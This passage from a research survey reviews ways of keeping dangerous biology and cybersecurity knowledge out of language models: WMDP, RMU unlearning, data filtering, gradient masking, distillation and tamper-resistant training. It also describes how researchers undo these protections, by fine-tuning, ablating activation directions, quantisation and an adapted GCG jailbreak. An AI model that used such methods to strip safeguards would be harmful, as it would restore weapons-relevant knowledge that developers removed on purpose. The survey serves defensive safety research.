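Much of this research relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000.

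A public test that asked how to build a weapon would help attackers, so the WMDP questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to dangerous knowledge, closely related to it, or a component of it. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and lawyers checked the test against US export controls. A model's score is therefore indirect evidence of how much dangerous knowledge it has.

To check whether the substitute works, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. The model they tested scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. The margin of error is around eight points because there are so few questions, but the result suggests that the public test is a reasonably good proxy for knowledge of more dangerous material.

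Low scores on WMDP are more informative than high ones. A model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, but one that does well may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also proposed a method for lowering the score, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that the later layers use. RMU fine-tunes the model so that, at one chosen layer, the activations for dangerous text become useless and those for ordinary text stay the same. It minimises the sum of two terms:

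L_forget = average over dangerous text of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over ordinary text of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here h_old(t) is the original model's activation for token t, and h_new(t) is the activation in the model being trained. The vector u has length 1, and the developer picks its direction at random once and then keeps it fixed. c sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and α sets the weight of ordinary text.

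Suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target, c times u, is (6, 8). A token in a dangerous passage starts with the activation (1.6, −1.2), at a squared distance of 104 from the target. If training moves the activation to (7, 6), the squared distance falls to 5. Training moves the activations of all tokens in dangerous passages toward this same target, so the later layers receive nearly the same large, meaningless vector for each one. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing large activations from the early layers.

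RMU changes the weights of only three layers, which saves memory. The forget set consisted of hacking documents from GitHub and biology papers that the question writers had used. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Ordinary biology text would have been more precise, but it worked less well because it tended to reteach the model the unwanted knowledge. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

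### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench rates a model's conversation out of 10. Each cell of the table gives the score before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
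| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

A model that knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, Zephyr's biology score corresponds to knowing 52% of the answers before unlearning and 8% afterwards. Earlier methods did far worse. LLMU, for example, lowered Zephyr's raw biology score only to 59.5% and left it barely able to hold a conversation, with an MT-Bench score of 1.00.

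RMU lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly, but it caused larger losses in virology and computer security, where it also removed introductory knowledge that students and defenders need.

Unlearning did well in two early tests of robustness. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also tried GCG, a program that searches for text strings that jailbreak a model. On one question from each field, GCG jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but a version unlearned with an early form of the method still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or seven hours of computing.

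Li and colleagues assumed a threat model in which a company keeps its model's weights private. Customers may fine-tune the model through the company's service, but the company can unlearn dangerous knowledge afterwards, just before it makes the customer's version available. Li and colleagues therefore left out attackers who fine-tune a model after the unlearning, and said that their method does not address this risk for open-weight models.

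### Clearing the noise

A few months later, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, explained much of RMU's effect by comparing the activations of the original and unlearned Zephyr models on dangerous prompts. The unlearned model added a large vector in a fixed direction, which the note called "junk", and this made its answers incoherent.

They estimated the direction by averaging the difference between the two models' activations, then removed it. If û is a vector of length 1 in that direction, each activation a becomes

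a′ = a − (a · û) û

In the two-number example, unlearning changed the activation from (1.6, −1.2) to (7, 6) by adding 9 times (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of (7, 6) and (0.6, 0.8) is 9, so subtracting 9 times (0.6, 0.8) restores (1.6, −1.2) exactly. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and the recovery is only partial. On Zephyr, the subtraction restored about 71% of the points lost to RMU on the biology score and about 45% of those lost on the cybersecurity score.

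The researchers suspect that the rest of the loss occurs because RMU makes neurons that used to contribute to the right answers produce noise instead, so removing the noise doesn't restore their contribution. Their attempts to confirm this were inconclusive. One of RMU's developers replied that the method was meant for models with private weights, and wondered whether it should count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal.

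### Ten harmless documents

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning directly with refusal training. They tested three versions of Zephyr: the public RMU model, one they unlearned with NPO (described earlier, which treats forbidden answers as rejected ones), and one they trained to refuse questions on the same dangerous subjects. They counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so that a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge.

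They then fine-tuned each model on ten documents from the retain set, which contains material such as general biology and by definition excludes the knowledge WMDP tests. They also tried three attacks that add no training data. One removes the activation directions that the protection depends on, another puts an optimised string of text before the question, and the third deletes the few weights most responsible for the protection. The table gives the biology scores, which compare with 64.4% for the original model.

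| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten documents | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Fine-tuning on ten documents about other topics restored 92% of the lost points for RMU, 66% for NPO and 80% for refusal training, and lowered MMLU by less than two points. Those documents can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions, so the models must still have known the answers. Fine-tuning on a thousand documents restored the biology score completely in all three models.

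The optimised text comes from a modified version of GCG, an attack that RMU had resisted in its original form. Łucki and colleagues adapted it to stop the model from recognising the subject as dangerous, because RMU adds noise only after this recognition. They needed only six WMDP questions to develop it. GCG's earlier failure showed only that an attack designed to overcome refusals does not work unchanged on RMU.

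Unlearning made answers harder to read from the model's activations than refusal training did. Łucki and colleagues got the right answer from activations partway through the model 48.2% of the time after refusal training, compared with 31.8% after RMU. But the ten-document result shows that failing to read an answer from the activations is poor evidence that the weights no longer contain it.

### Facts that bring back other facts

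Deeb and Roger, whose recovery test came up earlier, offer a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the model would have learned that instead, and its weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the final weights no longer depend on which year was correct. In information theory this means

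I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

They couldn't measure this directly, so they used the retraining test. They took five groups of 157 facts, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. One of their datasets was a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, because in the original a model could use one answer to work out another. The recovery rate mentioned earlier is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's accuracy, after both had the same retraining. It was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, including RMU.

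The ratio slightly exaggerates the recovery, because a model that only guesses gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scored 65%, a ratio of 88% means a score of about 57%, which is roughly 80% of the original model's points above chance.

Applying RMU more forcefully did not solve the problem. On a dataset of historical dates, doing so cut the model's accuracy on ordinary material to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the dates.

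The method can also detect real removal. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays and then tried to make it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, accuracy after retraining stayed below 35%, close to the 31.2% reached by a model that had never seen the birthdays. Because of this result, they warn about tests that use fine-tuned facts. Dangerous knowledge normally comes from a model's original training.

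### Recovery by rounding

People also bring back unlearned knowledge without trying to. To run a large model on a cheap computer, they often quantise it, which means rounding its weights so that each takes up less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning. The simplest form of quantisation rounds each weight w to

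Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

and N is the number of bits per weight. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and N is 4, then Δ is 0.1. Suppose unlearning changed one of the weights from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the quantised model is the same as if the unlearning had never happened. With 8 bits, the steps are sixteen times finer and the two values stay distinct.

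Unlearning changes weights only slightly because developers want to preserve the model's other abilities. Popular unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, while Llama 3 8B's training peaked at 0.0003. Models made to forget news articles and the Harry Potter books, using methods that protect general ability, retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Larger changes to the weights reduce this recovery but can damage the model's other abilities.

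*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) still finds the problem, reporting a rise from about 13% to 54% on the news articles. Neither figure comes from dangerous knowledge, but the explanation applies to any method that barely changes the weights.

### Prompts compared with changes to the weights

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made the widest comparison. They used eight methods to unlearn dangerous biology from Llama 3 8B, saved models at several stages and added one public model, for a total of 65. They then attacked each model in eleven ways, five that used only prompts and six that changed the weights or activations. The table shows the best model from each method.

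| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
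| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Fine-tuning was the most effective attack. It took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Some of this fine-tuning used papers from the forget set, so the models may have learned a few answers again from those papers. But 16 steps is very little training, and Łucki and colleagues got similar results without such papers.

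Only TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, held up, but it damaged the model's ability to write fluent text so much that the model was of little use to an attacker or anyone else.

Che and colleagues argue that developers should use tampering tests even if they never release their weights. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, and users may later find better ones. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the removed knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attacks, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 models. Fine-tuning results can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of how much unknown prompts might recover.

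### How much harder unlearning makes an attack

These tests leave little doubt that most of the knowledge stays in the weights. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly obscures knowledge, as refusal training does. Their results support this best for RMU, which was easier to undo than refusal training. NPO was harder to undo, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

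Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a model can be safe even if some dangerous knowledge remains, as long as that knowledge is hard enough to reach. Whether unlearning makes it hard enough to reach depends mostly on who has the weights.

Reversing unlearning in an open-weight model takes little extra effort. Anyone who can run a short fine-tuning job can do it, and only one person has to do it and share the result. It may even happen by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. This matters more as open-weight models improve. According to *TamperBench* (2026), which describes a shared toolkit for tampering tests, the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

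Unlearning looks more useful if the weights are private. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack raised the score of the model unlearned with representation rerouting from 26% to only 28%, while fine-tuning raised it to 66%. The strongest attacks in Łucki and colleagues' study, including the optimised text, also required access to the model's internals, so an outsider who can only type prompts has to find a working attack by trial and error.

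This protection is probably weaker than the table suggests. Che and colleagues looked for single prompts that would work on every question, whereas a real attacker can adapt to each answer and keep trying. Deeb and Roger cite a study in which people jailbroke RMU by hand, although it had resisted many automated attacks. Persistent rewording also recovered most of the facts about invented authors in the Microsoft study described earlier. Commercial providers already combine refusal training with filters, and none of these experiments measured how much protection unlearning would add.

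### Harmless parts and useful knowledge

Even an unlearning method that withstood every attack would leave two problems, according to Barez and colleagues. One is that a model may be able to reconstruct the removed knowledge from what remains. It could rebuild a technique for breaking into computers from basic programming concepts, or derive another way to make a chemical after the developer removes the usual one. The pieces of knowledge it combines might each be harmless and widely useful, so the developer can't remove them all without ruining the model.

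This argument is mainly theoretical, because Barez and colleagues did not measure how often models rebuild lost abilities. The models in the experiments above were also fairly weak reasoners. The danger should grow as models get better at reasoning, and a model that can search the web might look up some of the missing facts.

Existing tests can't settle whether unlearning removes a model's dangerous abilities. WMDP mostly checks whether a model knows certain facts, and a model could fail it and still work out a procedure when given time. Deeb and Roger say that their method can't test for abilities either, because it requires questions that are independent of one another. Nearly all programming questions, for example, draw on the same skill, so retraining a model on half of them would teach it to answer the other half.

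The other problem is that defenders need much of the same knowledge. Someone repairing a computer network has to understand how attackers get in, and a vaccine researcher has to understand the virus. This problem arises in practice, since RMU also damages a model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to notice them in new situations. A model may also be worse at recognising dangerous requests if it doesn't know what makes them dangerous.

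Li and colleagues propose giving the public an unlearned model and letting approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, use the original. The company then has to verify who its customers are and what they intend to do. This could work for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one, because a company that releases both versions can't control who downloads the original.

Better access control also does not help if the dangerous knowledge is too closely connected to useful knowledge to separate. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to keep each kind of dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the network, and lists this as an open problem for both that method and filtering training data. Some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

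### Methods and tests in 2026

Researchers have since tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) adds a training technique to NPO for this purpose. With ordinary NPO, fine-tuning Zephyr on 60 examples from the forget set raised its biology score from 26% to 63%, about the original model's score. With the new technique, the score rose only to 36%.

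Such results often hold only up to a certain amount of retraining. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) applied a similar approach to dishonest answers instead of dangerous knowledge. In one version of the model, about 3% of answers were deceptive after ten retraining examples and 88.3% after twenty-five. An attacker with the weights could easily find fifteen more examples. The sixty examples in the November result are also a small amount of retraining, so that result doesn't show how the new technique would hold up against a determined attacker.

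Results also vary between methods and attacks. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a test that removes a direction from the activations, much like the one that exposed RMU. The test restored 64% of the lost points for NPO but produced no confirmed recovery for two other methods. One of these was GradDiff, although Che and colleagues had removed nearly all of its protection by fine-tuning.

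The general assessment of unlearning has changed little since 2024. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio included an unlearning method for comparison in their experiments with removable model parts, and a small amount of fine-tuning restored the knowledge the method was meant to remove.

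The November study and the WMDP experiments in *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both still used Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. Frontier models know far more biology and reason far better, so unlearning has more to remove and the model has more ways to reconstruct what was removed. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a frontier model.

### Whether developers use it

No leading developer appears to have reported using unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a released model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI developers, listed possible protections against biological misuse in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). It marked unlearning as experimental and noted that only some of its members' safety frameworks mention it. It also warned that people may be able to reverse unlearning with modest effort and that models may infer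 the missing knowledge from what remains.

One reason Anthropic gave for filtering harmful information out of training data is that it is hard to remove after training. The company has not used its removable-parts method in any production model and says it may never do so.

Tests of an OpenAI model also provide indirect evidence. In April 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filtering of biological content switched off. The model scored higher than every human expert on tests of expert biology and knowledge relevant to biosecurity. OpenAI could have changed the model before release, but at that stage it still had the knowledge, and the filter was a separate layer of protection.

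## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during training

Fine-tuning on ten harmless documents restored most of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed, because that knowledge was still in the weights. If a model never learns a subject, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. Several methods try to prevent a model from learning a subject, but they demand more work than unlearning because the developer has to plan for them before training or train a second model.

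### Filtering the training data

The simplest method is to delete text about dangerous subjects before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on dangerous biology with a filter that has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these words stay in the training data. About 92% of documents pass at this stage, at very little cost.
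2. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The developer deletes those above a chosen threshold.

The second stage took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and deleted every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of those in the main training data. For another version, they added the second stage for the last 50 billion tokens, which cut the share of documents deleted there from 9.4% to 5.0%.

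O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so some scores in the unlearning experiments may overstate what the models knew. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder test, they had each model rate the answers separately so that it couldn't compare them. The filtered models scored near chance on this test and showed no loss of general knowledge.

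To test whether an attacker could teach the filtered models the missing subject, the researchers fine-tuned them on the biology papers in the forget set for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. By comparison, Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps to undo most unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge.

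This is a large improvement, but the attack still needed little compute. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two processors. A casual user might not bother, but a small company or a determined individual could use much more compute.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a model's WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing with the formula used earlier, accuracy fell from about 12% to about 8%. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment could not show much, and the team did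 not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the effect.

The Anthropic team also found that a filter is hard to judge without training a model on its output. Of six classifiers, a version of Claude given written instructions best recognised harmful documents in an artificial test. But when the team added it as a second filtering stage, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained without any filter.

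Some developers already filter their data. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues list several other companies that report filtering, but none of these had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that work with genes and proteins instead of text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Until that study, nobody had tested how well such filtering withstands further training.

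### Filtering single words

Deleting whole documents removes a lot of harmless text and can miss short dangerous passages in documents about something else. Models can learn from such passages. GPT-2's developers, for example, found that it had picked up some French from occasional quotations in its English training documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. A classifier marks tokens that belong to the unwanted subject, and the developer replaces them with a placeholder and does not train the model to predict them. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

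To measure the effect, they calculated how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest token-filtered model, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train that model. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, with a figure of about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and in answering health questions it claimed that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

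An attacker needed 13 times as many medical tokens to raise this model to the unfiltered model's level as to raise a model unlearned with RMU. For a model trained on filtered documents, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many as for the RMU model. Document filtering gave much weaker protection here than in *Deep Ignorance*, possibly because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted too much rather than too little. As the models grew, all the protections became easier to reverse relative to the computing power used in training, and RMU weakened fastest.

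Barez and colleagues worried that a model without dangerous knowledge might fail to recognise dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions but answer others. The token-filtered model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

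Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily distinguish words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't. This would let it refuse a whole subject but not make finer distinctions. The filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably couldn't train such a model to help with vaccines but refuse questions about weapons if the filter had removed text about both.

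### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Every filter makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier can catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A filter that flagged fewer documents would keep more of the useful text but also more of the dangerous text.

Cloud and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024 called gradient routing. The developer keeps all the text but controls which parameters learn from it. Shilov and colleagues improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of each layer for the dangerous subject, and training works as follows:

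- On text labelled as dangerous, the model makes its predictions with all its parameters, but only the reserved ones change.
- On text labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are off, so the others learn to work without them.
- On text without a confident label, all the parameters are on and all of them can change.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

A model with two parameters shows why gradient masking tolerates missing labels. Suppose its answer to a virology question is r + f, where r is an ordinary parameter and f is a reserved one. The right answer is 10, both parameters start at 0, and each training step moves a parameter by a tenth of the error. With filtering, there is no f, so if the filter misses a virology document, the error is 10 and r moves by 1. With gradient masking, the labelled virology documents may already have raised f to 9 and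 left r at 0. The error on an unlabelled document is then only 1, so r moves by 0.1. After the developer deletes f, the model keeps a tenth as much from that document as it would have with filtering.

A further advantage of real networks is that unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes the reserved parameters, even though nothing forces it to. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect, which they called absorption, and Shilov and colleagues found it by comparing the gradients.

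To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

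This tolerance could matter more for larger models. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model at every size they tested. If the same holds for dangerous text, filters will have to become more accurate as datasets grow. But the comparison is loose, because attackers design poisoned documents to have a strong effect, while a stray biology paper may teach a model very little.

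Shilov and colleagues also trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Deleting biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
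| Also deleting medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original data contained roughly 137 million biology tokens, so the attacker had to supply about two thirds of that amount. Gradient masking resisted fine-tuning as well as the strict filter did, and it preserved more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. It needs about 5% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

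In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into GRAM, the method with removable parts mentioned earlier. One training run produces a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Anthropic points out that the developer can configure this model in 16 ways, by keeping or removing each module. A company could let approved virologists use the virology module and delete all four modules before releasing the weights.

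GRAM also worked better than filtering when half the training text had no label. After the developer removed the modules, the model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The model trained on filtered text did as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. By this measure both models still had some knowledge of the subjects, but small models learn much of what they need to predict any text, such as grammar, from harmless documents.

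Roland and colleagues tested models of up to five billion parameters, and the separation improved with size. Their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens for fine-tuning, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the training that turns a raw model into an assistant would weaken the separation.

### Distilling an unlearned model

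If a developer has already trained a model on dangerous text, it can train a second model to imitate the first. This is called distillation. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. For each passage x, training minimises

Σ p_teacher(y | x) · log(p_teacher(y | x) / p_student(y | x))

where the sum covers every possible next token y. The result is zero when the student's probabilities are the same as the teacher's.

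*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines this with unlearning. The developer first makes the teacher unlearn the dangerous subject, then distils it into a student. Suppose the teacher's weights still encode that the answer to a question is B, but after unlearning the teacher gives each of four options a probability of 25%. The student would see the same probabilities if the answer were A, C or D, so it can't learn from them that the answer is B. If the student starts from random weights, it doesn't inherit the teacher's hidden knowledge either. Fine-tuning can bring back the right answer in the teacher, but the student never learned it.

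Distillation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the student only if the teacher's outputs don't reveal it. Models in the TOFU experiments seemed to have forgotten facts about invented authors until someone reworded the questions. If the distillation text leads the teacher to reveal such facts, the student can learn them.

Lee and colleagues also developed a version called UNDO, which adds random noise to the unlearned model's weights and then uses distillation to repair the damage. UNDO resisted fine-tuning better than other unlearning methods at every attack strength they tried. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, these experiments used models with at most 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps.

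Distillation takes far more computing power than ordinary unlearning, because the student model needs a substantial training run. If a company already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, unlearning the subject first adds little computation.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training leaves the data alone and tries to make fine-tuning attacks fail. The best-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, checks how much dangerous knowledge the attack recovers, and adjusts the original weights to reduce it. In outline, TAR minimises

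L_retain(θ) + λ · average over simulated attacks of L_safety(attack(θ))

where θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L_retain measures lost general ability, L_safety measures recovered dangerous knowledge, and λ sets the balance between them.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR's protection survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. In a later comparison by Che and colleagues, TAR held up best but ruined the model's writing. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it was delicate and needed a lot of computation, and they cite two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly. A likely weakness is that developers can simulate only some of the attacks people might try.

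O'Brien and colleagues instead tested circuit breaking, described earlier as representation rerouting. This method trains the model so that its activations on dangerous text no longer resemble the original ones. They also tried adding latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's activations to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them. Both versions did well against prompt-based attacks, but fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid their protection.

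O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false information about the dangerous subject. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then mixed the altered papers into the last stage of training. This hardly slowed the attacks, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false papers still taught the models how to guess the answers to biology questions.

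The most promising recent result combines filtering with suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and, at intervals, ran gradient ascent on medical text to make them worse at predicting it. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to match an unfiltered model as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression makes the models somewhat worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as the models grew. TAR also looked strong until other researchers attacked it, so DETER, which dates from November 2026, needs similar tests.

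### Supplying the missing knowledge

These methods all limit what is in the weights, but a user can still put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. When the models also received the abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. A model can find an answer in a text without having studied the subject. Shilov and colleagues expect gradient masking to have the same weakness.

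Circuit breaking did help here. It disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, wherever the text comes from, so the protected models often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. But none of their models withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts.

For a hosted model, this weakness can be useful. A provider could filter dangerous biology out of the training data and give approved researchers access to a database that contains it, without having to train a second model. But with an open-weight model, anyone can connect it to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers.

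In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that such a model would give an attacker little extra help, because a person who can find the papers can also read them. O'Brien (2026) has since withdrawn this argument in a forum post, writing that the original paper may have painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering". Chatbots in 2025 mostly answered questions, but people now use AI agents to carry out long projects. O'Brien knows how to program and still gets a lot of help from agents that run experiments around the clock. An attacker with the right papers could get similar help from a model that can read them, plan the work and correct mistakes.

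### Reasoning without the missing facts

The objection that a model may rebuild removed knowledge from what remains applies to filtering as well as unlearning. A commenter on O'Brien's original forum announcement gave the example of a user asking a model that has never read about bombs to design a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. The model might work out an answer from ordinary physics and chemistry.

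The experiments above can't properly test whether a frontier model can reconstruct knowledge that its developer filtered out of its training data, because their largest models had only 6.9 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of this on a frontier model.

The closest evidence comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot AI. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity material, but kept general programming, in the training text and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-parameter class that it planned to release with open weights. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

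Filtering therefore removed only about a tenth of the score, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong hacking abilities. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the limit of what attackers can do.

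The result does not show how K3.1 Pro kept its ability. It may have worked out attack techniques from its knowledge of programming, or learned them from material the filter missed. Either way, removing text about hacking did not remove most of the skill. O'Brien also considers the effect weak.

Filtering may work better in biology. A good programmer can find a flaw by studying the code and testing ideas on a computer, but scientists had to run experiments to learn which mutations make a virus spread through the air. Reasoning alone is less likely to produce such facts, so a model without them would have to look them up. The *Deep Ignorance* models could already use such facts when the prompt included them.

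## Running models on encrypted data

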